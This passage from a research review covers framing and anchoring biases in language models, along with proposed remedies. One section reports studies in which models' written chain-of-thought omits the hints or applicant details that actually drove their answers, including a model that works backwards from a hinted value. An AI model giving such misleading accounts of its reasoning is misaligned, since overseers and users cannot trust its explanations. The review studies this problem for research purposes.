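The first remedy adds an instruction before the conversational prompt, telling the model to identify the probabilities of both outcomes, base its advice on them and the facts of the case, and ignore whether the wording is positive or negative. A model given the loss version of the startup question then has to work out the 60% chance of success itself and give it as much weight as if the user had stated it. The model can still answer the two versions differently because their wording still differs.

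The second remedy is the paired restatement, which Zhang and colleagues call probability canonicalization. Both versions of the startup question now give, in the same sentence, a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome.

The table shows the results for 32 held-out scenarios and three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each percentage comes from 1,152 pairs of answers.

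| Condition | Startup question, gain version | Startup question, loss version | Advice changed | Yes and no reversed | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 60% chance it will succeed | 40% chance it will not | 36.8% | 0.95% | 0.36 |
| Conversational rewrite | the same odds in a natural message | the same odds in a natural message | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
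| Rewrite with instruction | as above, after the instruction | as above, after the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 60% it will, 40% it will not | identical to the gain version | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

The 6.7% in the last row is almost certainly noise rather than a remaining framing effect. Once both versions contain the same sentence, comparing them is the same as running one prompt twice, and repeated runs of a single prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time. The remedy would have scored about as well on a model that was extremely sensitive to framing. It makes advice more consistent without making the model any better at handling a frame, so a loss-worded sentence that the rewriting misses should have its usual effect.

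The instruction directly tests whether a model can discount a frame when asked, and the model partly can. If about 7 points of the 34.2% are run-to-run variation, the instruction removed roughly two fifths of the rest.

The answer format may have made the instruction less effective. The models had to give their recommendation first and their explanation last. Unless a model reasoned privately beforehand, it had to commit to its advice before writing down the missing probability. The "think carefully" prompt had much the same problem in the anchoring experiments.

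With the instruction, the number of pairs whose answers reversed between yes and no also rose, from 6 to 18. Zhang and colleagues don't regard a rise this small as reliable, but it is a reason not to assume that the remaining changes were milder.

Agreement between the two versions also doesn't show which advice the startup user ends up with. The paired sentence might lead to "uncertain", as the gain version did in the example, or to "no". It always puts the good outcome first, and that order could have its own effect. Comparing it with a sentence that begins with the 40% would show how neutral it is.

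### Who recognizes the frame?

In the experiment, a template filled in both probabilities, so no model had to recognize that a sentence was framed. In a deployed system, a person or program would have to find the probability, work out which outcome it belongs to and state the complement correctly. This isn't always simple. If the startup user writes that there is a 40% chance of losing money, the complement is a 60% chance of not losing money, which includes breaking even. Rewriting this as a 60% chance of profit would remove the original framing but introduce a factual error. Consistency training, which teaches a model to answer both wordings alike, would avoid the need to rewrite each question.

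The model can also write the opposite version itself. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) proposes a method in which the model answers the question, identifies its framing as positive or negative, and rewrites the question with the opposite framing. It then drafts a short guideline for treating both versions fairly and revises its answer. The method takes four model calls per question. On BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, it reduced the average gap in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% across eight models. Simple instructions to avoid bias were less reliable. On a second test, which counted harmful replies, they reduced the total but often left the gap between wordings.

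The BBQ result is less impressive than it sounds, because Lim and colleagues used only questions that lack the information needed to answer them. The right response is always "unknown", so a remedy that made a model say "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score. They also did not test gain and loss odds. Still, the method shows how a system might supply the missing frame without a template.

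It may matter whether the opposite wording replaces the original or is added to it. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, kept the original frame and offered the models more information. Their four scenarios pair a safe option with a gamble, like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Without further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording, depending on the model. The models could then ask for two, three or four of seven information cards, some of which restate the outcomes as what the options keep or lose.

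The cards reduced the gap in most cases, but in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit did it fall reliably within 10 points. GPT-4o-mini's gap dropped from 60 points to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. GPT-4.1 did best, going from 62 points to 4, but even that result is hard to interpret because most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so a push toward safety could only raise its rate of safe choices under loss wording, which went from 38% to 96%. That would have shrunk the gap even if the model had stayed just as sensitive to the wording.

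Two versions that a researcher considers equivalent may also read differently. With cards, nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one outbreak scenario. In the loss version, 400 people will die for certain, while the gain version mentions only the 200 who will be saved. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that these may not read as exact complements, since the gain version doesn't state what happens to the others. Giving both numbers would remove the ambiguity, which is a reason to use canonicalization apart from any effect on bias.

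### Slanted stories

Much of the framing in ordinary writing comes from what the writer emphasizes and doesn't involve probabilities. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of framing with a benchmark called FRAGILE, which contains 24,070 decisions between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Language models rewrote each decision under instructions to keep the facts and change the narration, generally to favor the option the tested model had not chosen.

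One kind of rewrite emphasizes a particular value. For example, a social media post with a harmful ideology is described as "a post unsafe for people" in one version and as a contested idea that opens a debate in another. A second kind describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. The third kind makes one option more vivid, for example by replacing "censor the post" with a description of hitting the censor button and stopping the post from spreading.

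Hwang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and counted a flip when the most frequent answer changed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flipped in 28.6% of cases overall, Mistral-7B-Instruct in 21.9% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 32.3%. They also measured flips after plain paraphrases, the kind of control Yang and colleagues recommend. For Llama, value-laden narration caused flips in 39.9% of cases, compared with 18.0% for paraphrases of the same scenarios. The difference was smaller for the time horizon (30.2% against 23.3%). Vivid wording caused slightly fewer flips than paraphrasing (17.4% against 18.5%), so there is little sign that vividness itself affected Llama's decisions.

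The value-laden stories probably do affect models' answers, but some of the effect may come from facts that changed in the rewriting. An automated judge gave the rewrites high marks for preserving facts, including a perfect score for a story about sacrificing a child. In the original, the sacrifice could prevent a disaster that "might" end civilization. In the rewrite, the disaster is certain and only the sacrifice will prevent it.

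### Stronger framing or chance?

Hwang and colleagues then told the models to evaluate the options objectively. The flip rate rose to 50.7% for Llama, 52.3% for Mistral and 53.1% for Qwen. Asking for a chain of thought also raised it, to 58.3% for Qwen overall and 60.1% for Llama on the value-laden stories. They conclude that such prompts amplify framing sensitivity.

Rates so close to half suggest another explanation. If a model picks option A with probability $a$ for the original story and $b$ for the rewrite, and the two picks are independent, they differ with probability

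$$a(1-b) + b(1-a),$$

which is one half whenever either $a$ or $b$ is one half. An instruction that turned the model's answer to just one of the versions into a coin toss would therefore produce flips in 50% of cases, even if the framing had no influence at all.

The benchmark has a second measure that can help to separate the two explanations. It adds up the changes in the probabilities of the two options:

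$$L_1 = |p_A - q_A| + |p_B - q_B|,$$

where $p$ refers to the original story and $q$ to the rewrite. Hwang and colleagues call a shift large if it is at least 0.3. Suppose that the probability of option A falls from 90% to 65%. The decision holds, but $L_1$ is 0.5, so the case counts as a large shift without a flip, which is a hidden error.

If framing drives the flips, they should be much more common after large shifts than after small ones. This was true for Llama without the instruction. The paper gives two different breakdowns of the same 28.6%. In one, flips accompanied 72% of large shifts and 20% of small ones. In the other, they accompanied 52% and 15%.

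With the instruction, Llama and Qwen were no more likely to flip their answers after a large shift in probabilities than after a small one. Llama's answer flipped about 51% of the time after both large shifts (27.6% of all cases with a flip, 26.7% without) and small ones (23.1% with, 22.5% without). Qwen's flipped about 53% of the time after either. Mistral's answers still flipped somewhat more often after large shifts, at 62% against 46%.

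For Llama and Qwen, the instruction seems to have made the answers close to random or disrupted the procedure that read them. There is little evidence that it strengthened the effect of the frames. Paraphrasing the stories with the instruction in place would test this directly. If paraphrases also flipped the answers in half of the cases, the frames would not be the cause. Either way, the instruction did harm, because replacing biased answers with random ones doesn't help the user.

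The chain-of-thought results can't be fully explained by chance, since 60.1% is well above half. But the models had only 150 tokens for both their reasoning and their decision, and some may have run out of space. Other experiments with more capable models are less discouraging. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 23 models whether they agreed that someone should, or should not, take some action in an ethical dilemma. Their index is the gap between the highest and lowest rates at which a model endorses the action across four wordings. It was 0.48 for the version of xAI's Grok-4.1 without reasoning and 0.23 for the version with it. Other families improved less, and in some scenarios reasoning made the answers less consistent. The paired versions may also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

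The wording of the two instructions helps explain their different results. The FrameBench-HPS instruction specifies the cue and the operation that undoes it, whereas an instruction to be objective about a slanted story doesn't identify the slant or how to correct for it. The models may also have contributed to the difference, since one experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used only small open models.

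### VALIGN and its system instruction

VALIGN, the remedy Hwang and colleagues propose, combines a prompt with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. VALIGN does not change the model's weights, but it needs access to the model's internals. The prompt is a system instruction to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and "let your core values guide your judgment".

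The internal changes apply to the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that represents this token. VALIGN first adds a direction $w$, which comes from the model's internal state when a prompt asks it what values guide its decisions. It then removes four directions, $v_1$ to $v_4$, along which changes in time horizon and vividness move the model's state the most:

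$$h^* = h + \alpha w, \qquad h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4} (h^* \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push toward $w$. The product $h^* \cdot v_i$ measures how far the state extends along direction $v_i$, and the subtraction reduces that extent to zero. For example, removing the first-axis direction from the state $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. After the subtraction, later layers get no information from that direction at this position, whether it came from the framing or from the facts.

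The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped, averaged over the three kinds of rewriting.

| Remedy | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 21.9 | 32.3 |
| Instruction to be objective | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Instruction to rely on values, before the prompt | 29.0 | 24.0 | 26.9 |
| Instruction to rely on values, after the prompt | 29.6 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| Instruction to rely on values, as a system instruction | 20.8 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
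| Full VALIGN | 13.2 | 18.2 | 21.1 |

The system instruction accounted for about half of the improvement in Llama and almost all of it in Qwen. In Mistral, both the instruction and the full method did little. These results count against the claim that prompts only amplify framing, because the instruction is itself a prompt and lowered the flip rate in all three models. It worked best as a system instruction. When the same text came before or after the prompt, Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than with no remedy. It is unclear why the position matters so much, though instruction tuning may teach models to give system text more weight.

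In Llama, the internal changes help mainly in combination. Full VALIGN cut flips caused by the time horizon from 30.2% with no remedy to 13.3%. When Hwang and colleagues kept the rest of the method but did not remove the four directions, the rate rose to 45.6%, so adding the values direction did harm unless the removal offset it. Without the system instruction, the rate was 39.0%, also higher than with no remedy. Two of the parts that supposedly stabilize the model can therefore destabilize it when a third is missing, which is a reason for caution about using the method on a new model.

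Llama's 13.2% is also lower than the 18% to 23% that paraphrases caused without a remedy. VALIGN may therefore be making Llama's decisions steadier in general. That would be welcome if the model still changed its answer when the facts changed, but the flip rate doesn't measure this.

VALIGN's effect on hidden shifts, where the decision held but the probabilities shifted, is less clear than its effect on flips. Hidden shifts fell from 12.7% to 6.8% of cases in Mistral and from 16.9% to 13.8% in Qwen. Llama's figure with VALIGN is 4.9%, but the paper gives its figure without any remedy as 4.3% in one breakdown and 17.9% in another, so it's unclear whether VALIGN reduced hidden shifts in Llama.

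The paper also defines the measure inconsistently. An appendix halves $L_1$, so the fall from 90% to 65% would score 0.25 and count as small. The halved version can't exceed 1, and the shifts reported for Mistral and Qwen vary too widely to fit that limit. The paper apparently used the unhalved version for those two models, which makes a large shift one of at least 15 percentage points.

### Consistent advice and good advice

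None of these consistency scores measures whether the advice is good. The startup prompt omits the possible profit and how badly the user needs the $8,000, so there is no correct recommendation to compare with the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that advice can be stable but inappropriate, and Elkins and Chun note that a model could consistently give harmful advice and still count as robust on their index.

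FRAGILE allows a more direct check because some of its source questions have reference answers. On triage questions, VALIGN raised accuracy in all three models, by between 0.2 and 8.2 points. On the role conflicts, it raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points but lowered Llama's for every kind of rewriting. The worst result was on the value-laden versions, where Mistral's accuracy fell by 18.8 points to 42.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Yet across all the value-laden stories, VALIGN made Mistral's decisions more consistent, cutting flips from 36.3% to 31.5%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the role conflicts require weighing the strength of each obligation, while VALIGN pushes the model toward its own stated values.

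## Longer reasoning and decision biases

Written reasoning had mixed results against anchoring and framing. In one experiment, asking for a chain of thought increased the number of flipped decisions, but the models had little room to write and no special training in reasoning. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they are a better test of whether longer thinking reduces bias. Kraishan tested six biases in such models and found no reliable reduction. In experiments on haggling and gambling, reasoning models did better in at least some conditions. The results seem to depend mostly on whether the task includes something the model can calculate or check.

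### The prediction from psychology

The case for longer reasoning comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast judgment (System 1) from slow judgment (System 2). The theory is the basis of the Anti-DP prompt, and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference between the two systems: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People often answer that the ball costs 10 cents, and so did GPT-3, an early language model. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents.

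If written reasoning helps a model as System 2 helps a person, a model that reasons for longer should correct more of its quick first answers and be less biased. The puzzle is a favourable case, though, because simple arithmetic exposes the wrong answer, whereas a manager has no similar way to notice that a budget has moved toward an irrelevant number.

### Thirty scenarios and a signed score

Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. These were anchoring, framing, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan because of what one has already spent), availability (judging events likely because examples come easily to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). The seven models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek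 and Qwen families. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family, except GPT-5.1, which he compared with itself with reasoning switched off. Each model answered each version of a scenario ten times at each setting. The total was 12,350 calls, including those for a test of one extra instruction.

An anchoring item from Malberg and colleagues can illustrate the score. A marketing manager must choose an allocation, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for promoting a new service on social media. The trigger version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Suppose that a model reads the control version ten times and picks 40% six times and 50% four times. These are options 5 and 6, so the average option is 5.4. With the trigger, it picks 50% once, 60% eight times and 70% once, for an average of 7. There are ten steps between the first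 option and the last, so the score is

$$s = \frac{7.0 - 5.4}{10} = 0.16.$$

The anchor has raised the average allocation by 16 percentage points.

### Tokens requested and tokens used

Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. The table gives the average number each reasoning model actually used per call.

| Ceiling requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
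|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the ceilings on reasoning tokens but never came near the higher ones. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the calls converted each ceiling into a general effort level, and all three levels produced about the same amount of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the ceiling was zero, and they exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. Using the requested ceilings to measure reasoning would have wrongly shown an eightfold increase for GPT-5.1. Kraishan therefore related bias to the tokens actually used, and excluded the zero-ceiling answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

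No reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning sibling. The average absolute bias score was 0.031 higher with reasoning (p = .157). If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 16% of the time, so this isn't good evidence that reasoning increases bias. But any general benefit on these items is probably small, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074 and the non-reasoning siblings' scores averaged roughly 0.25.

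Using more tokens did not reliably reduce bias in any model. Claude's average score rose by about 0.003 with each doubling of its reasoning length, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's rose by 0.008 per doubling, a statistically significant increase, but the model effectively had only two levels of reasoning, off and on. The results stop at about 3,400 tokens per answer, so they don't show what much longer reasoning would do.

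### Can a rational answer count as bias?

The unsigned score measures bias only if both versions of a scenario call for the same answer, which may not be true for loss aversion. Loss aversion had the most extreme average of the six biases, at −0.586, but Kraishan suggests that a decision-maker that maximised expected value would shift its answers in the same way. If so, the score counts a sensible response as a large bias. Loss aversion accounts for roughly a third of the average unsigned score, so a model that became more rational on those five items could look more biased overall.

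Chance also inflates the unsigned score. Suppose the trigger has no effect on a model's choices, but they vary with a standard deviation of one option. With ten answers per version on an 11-point scale, the two averages will still differ slightly, and the unsigned score will average about 0.04, which is as large as the gap between the reasoning models and their counterparts. These problems weaken the comparison, but they are not evidence that reasoning helped.

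In the signed scores, only anchoring went in the same direction as the human bias, averaging +0.163. Framing averaged −0.336 and was negative in all seven models, as were loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias. Availability was close to zero. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality into the opposite errors.

A difference in scoring could also explain the pattern. The formula of Malberg and colleagues is

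$$m = k \cdot \frac{|a_1 - y_1| - |a_2 - y_2|}{\max\left(|a_1 - y_1|,\ |a_2 - y_2|\right)},$$

where $a_1$ is normally the answer to the control version, $a_2$ the answer to the trigger version, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are reference values. When the reference values are zero, the top line is control minus trigger. Kraishan's score is trigger minus control, yet Kraishan applied the benchmark's direction setting $k$ "as specified". Unless something else in the scoring compensated, the same answers would then get opposite signs under the two formulas. If the reference value is a high anchor, the signs agree, because moving up toward the anchor shortens the distance to it. An uncorrected $k$ could therefore make anchoring look human and most other biases look reversed. Kraishan intended positive scores to mean human-like bias and may have allowed for this. Rescoring the published answers would settle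 the question, and the unsigned results would stay the same either way.

### Restating the numbers

Kraishan also added a line to the anchoring prompts telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect. In the budget example, the anchor would still raise the allocation by more than 14 percentage points. Five of the seven models improved, and DeepSeek-V3 got worse.

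The p-value was .057, just above the usual threshold of .05. With five items, a test that counts only the direction of change can't reach that threshold at all. If the instruction did nothing, all five items would still move the same way with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625.$$

The thousands of calls don't solve this problem, because repeating a scenario makes its score more precise but doesn't show how a sixth scenario would turn out. Five scenarios can establish an effect that is large and similar in all of them, as they did for anchoring, even after a correction for testing six biases. They can't establish a small effect, or a large one that varies widely, such as the loss aversion result. They also can't rule out that reasoning helps with one particular bias, since five scenarios could miss a benefit and the average across all 30 could hide it.

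### Haggling and gambling

Reasoning did reduce anchoring in an experiment by Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* Two models haggled over 161 items from an online marketplace, twice per item in each condition. In one condition, the seller's instructions were to open with a price above its target, and the anchoring effect was the resulting loss to the buyer. The buyer's utility at a price $p$ is

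$$u_b(p) = \frac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\text{target}}},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the most the buyer should accept, which Takenami and colleagues set by a fixed rule. In one case, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530, which makes $p_{\max}$ $2,244. Without the tactic, the two settled at $2,150, a utility of 0.13. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450, a utility of −0.29. The buyer's loss was 0.42.

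The table gives the average loss for two reasoning models and the ordinary models that Takenami and colleagues compared them with.

| Buyer | Loss to the tactic | Loss when the buyer knew of the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less in both conditions than Qwen2.5, the model its developers built it from. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o unless it was told what the seller was doing. This is some evidence against the claim that deliberation alone corrects anchoring, though it is consistent with the weaker claim that deliberation helps a model use a warning. The test also mixes anchoring with hard bargaining. A seller instructed to start high may hold out for more throughout the conversation, and its opening price can be evidence of what it will accept. Resisting such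 a seller therefore takes negotiating skill as well as resistance to anchoring. Both reasoning models got better prices than their counterparts even when the seller used no tactic.

The evidence from gambles is stronger. Ge and colleagues, who found that reasoning models largely ignored whether choices were worded as gains or losses, also compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. But this evidence is narrow too, because the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers varied in order, wording and presentation.

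Training seems to have mattered more than a request to reason. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was in the conversational group, while the version with mathematical training was in the reasoning group. Asking conversational models for a one-sentence explanation generally brought their choices closer to the payoff-maximising ones, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may respond to that request by writing more without reasoning better. The study didn't control whether a model explained before or after choosing, and an explanation written afterwards can't have improved the choice.

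### Task, metric or model

The choice of models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Kraishan and Ge and colleagues both tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Framing barely affected these two models when they chose between gambles in Ge and colleagues' experiment, but it affected all seven models in Kraishan's. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, also resisted framing in Knipper and colleagues' large survey but showed no comparable gain on other biases, according to Kraishan's summary.

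A model can calculate a gamble's expected value, as it can calculate the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but a management scenario about a budget offers nothing comparable to calculate. When Ge and colleagues replaced the gambles' odds with a list of past payoffs, every leading model's choices moved away from the payoff-maximising ones, and most of the smaller reasoning models lost much of their advantage.

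Halimeh and colleagues compare two kinds of influence more cleanly, using the same six models, task and measure for both. Their 3,600 simulated shoppers each chose between two products in six grocery categories. When the website had already selected a product, shoppers kept it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high level of reasoning. When a label described one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, reasoning raised the share who chose it from 96% to 98%.

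Halimeh and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory. A preselected option works through inertia, which deliberation can overcome, while a label gives a deliberating shopper something to consider. But following the label may not be an error, since customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose between two similar products. This difference between preselection and labels may help to explain anchoring, because a number in the question can also look like information, and a model that reasons about the 87% may find grounds for taking it seriously. The models also differed greatly, and most of the average improvement came from a few of them. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, reasoning cut how often it kept the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is about chance.

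Model quality probably matters most when the reasoning comes from a prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a chain-of-thought reduced the tendency of four small models to favour an option because of its position. The bias grew in three of them, and in the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it reversed direction and became larger. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models were the least anchored of those they tested on the SynAnchors questions, though still anchored. Reasoning models learned to reason through further training, so their better results are at least partly evidence for changing the weights. Kraishan avoided this ambiguity by comparing results within Claude and within GPT-5.1, where only the reasoning changed and the weights stayed the same. The reasoning brought no benefit.

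The findings also conflict partly because the studies measure bias differently. Ge and colleagues judge choices by expected value, and Takenami and colleagues can use the price as their standard. Kraishan's score records only that an answer moved, so it can't distinguish a reasonable change from a biased one.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Experiments since 2023 give reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning lets readers spot the biases it doesn't remove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, starting with work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, who rearranged the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose wrong answers that fit the pattern, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning contained detailed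 justifications for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

A cue can have this effect even when the reasoning contributes to the answer. The cue stays in the prompt while the model writes, so it can influence each step, including which facts the model mentions and how much weight it gives them. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt for a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but a study of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce it. A model could produce an anchored budget in much the same way, listing good reasons for heavy spending without mentioning the 87%.

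In 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test on reasoning models, using hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Some newer models acknowledge hints more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledgment. A second method of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6%.

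Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, so users who see only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging whether a chain-of-thought is genuine by whether it mentions a hint, since it can reflect the model's reasoning without naming the hint, and can name a hint that had no influence. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to learn from the reasoning whether an irrelevant number changed the answer.

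Hidden influences also occur without planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed single details in loan, job and university applications and looked for effects that the models' reasoning didn't mention. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

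Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same two models that Takenami and colleagues tested in negotiations. On the loan applications, the two models had the same number of biases that went unmentioned in their reasoning, although not the same ones. QwQ's extra training had made it harder to anchor in a negotiation, but its written reasoning was no better than Qwen's as a guide to what had influenced its decisions.

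## Warnings about bias, and steering the model's internal states

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what influenced its answer, so some researchers examine its internal activations instead. *CogBias* does this after a simpler test of whether a warning in the prompt reduces bias. The warnings seemed to greatly reduce answer-order bias and worsen judgment biases, but both results depend heavily on the benchmark's scoring. The internal measurements mainly show that a model registers an instruction. In a separate experiment, having the model find and rewrite the misleading parts of a question improved accuracy far more than a warning did.

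### Four families of bias

The benchmark draws on four existing sets of questions. The judgment questions come from Malberg and colleagues and contain 100 pairs of prompts for each of 30 biases, including anchoring and framing. For information-processing biases, the model picks the better of two AI-written responses, then picks again with the order reversed. The social questions come from BBQ, and the response questions are opinion-poll items on which a model may favour an option because of its place in the list. The three models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024.

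When the prompt contained no warning about bias, the models picked the first option on about 78% of the opinion questions, compared with 36.8% for random choice. When they compared two responses, their choice depended on the order of the responses in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen.

Each family had its own warning. The warning for judgment questions told the model to think carefully and "base your decision only on the objective facts". The comparison prompt had no guidance. *CogBias* also includes prompts that encourage a bias, but uses them only for the internal measurements. The table shows the change in score in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

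| Family | What the added text tells the model | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Think carefully and use only objective facts | Match with the answer given without the trigger | −4.4 |
| Information processing | Judge content only, because the order is random | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Information processing | The same | Position independence | −0.9 |
| Social | Avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure | Accuracy | +5.9 |
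| Response | The options are in random order | Position independence | +40.5 |

The social result is unsurprising, since on the ambiguous BBQ questions the warning more or less tells the model the right answer. The large gain on the opinion questions needs a closer look. If a model picks the first option with frequency $p$, its position independence is

$$1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|.$$

A model that picks the first option 78% of the time scores 0.44, and a rise of 0.405 takes that to about 0.85. But many of the questions have more than two options, and the formula gives a perfect score to a model that picks the first option half the time. A model that chose at random would score only 0.74.

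A bigger problem is that, in the paper's example, the prompt with the warning also lists the options in a new order. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will get better. In the plain prompt, "Get better" comes first, so the model picks the first option every time and scores 0. With the options shuffled, that answer comes first a third of the time, and the score rises to 0.67 even though the warning had no effect and the model never preferred any position.

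The response-comparison task suggests that the shuffling accounted for much of the effect. In that task, the model saw every pair in both orders and was warned more explicitly, with an instruction not to let position influence its judgment. The warning made almost no difference.

### Did judgment get worse?

The judgment questions have no answer key, so an answer counts as accurate if it matches the one the same model gave without the biasing trigger. The table shows how often answers matched for six of the 30 biases.

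| Bias | Meaning | No warning | Warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overrating one's influence on events | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing | Choosing differently when the wording changes | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Halo effect | Letting one good trait colour the rest | 57.9% | 44.6% | −13.4 |
| Mental accounting | Treating money differently by its source or label | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
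| Disposition effect | Selling winning investments and keeping losing ones | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Giving too much weight to immediate rewards | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

With roughly 300 answers per bias in each condition, the gain for framing is only about twice its standard error. Among 30 biases, one gain of that size could easily occur by chance, but the drop of 21 points could not. The decline was not limited to a few biases. Anchoring was among the 20 biases outside the paper's lists of the five best and five worst results. If all 30 biases count equally, those 20 fell by about 4 points on average.

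The comparison prompt contained no guidance, so adding the warning lowered the score, and the drop can't be an artefact of comparing a warning with encouragement. It is less clear what the score measures, because a warning that made a model more rational could also lower its accuracy score. Suppose that a manager must allocate a budget, and a model answers 40% both with and without the trigger. With the warning, it reasons more carefully and answers 60%. If its reference answer came from the prompt without the warning, the new answer counts as an error, even if the warned model would also have answered 60% without the trigger.

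*CogBias* suggests that the warning may have interfered with useful rules of thumb, but the models may also be sensitive to added text in general. To help decide between these explanations, further tests could compare the models' answers with and without the trigger when the warning is present, and replace the warning with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Without these tests, the result shows that this warning changed the models' answers on judgment questions, often by a lot, but not that it made them more biased.

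The warning was also very general. It didn't name the bias, identify the misleading detail or say how to correct for it, unlike the instruction that reduced framing effects in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A claim that warnings backfire would need evidence from specific warnings too.

### The system message or the user's turn

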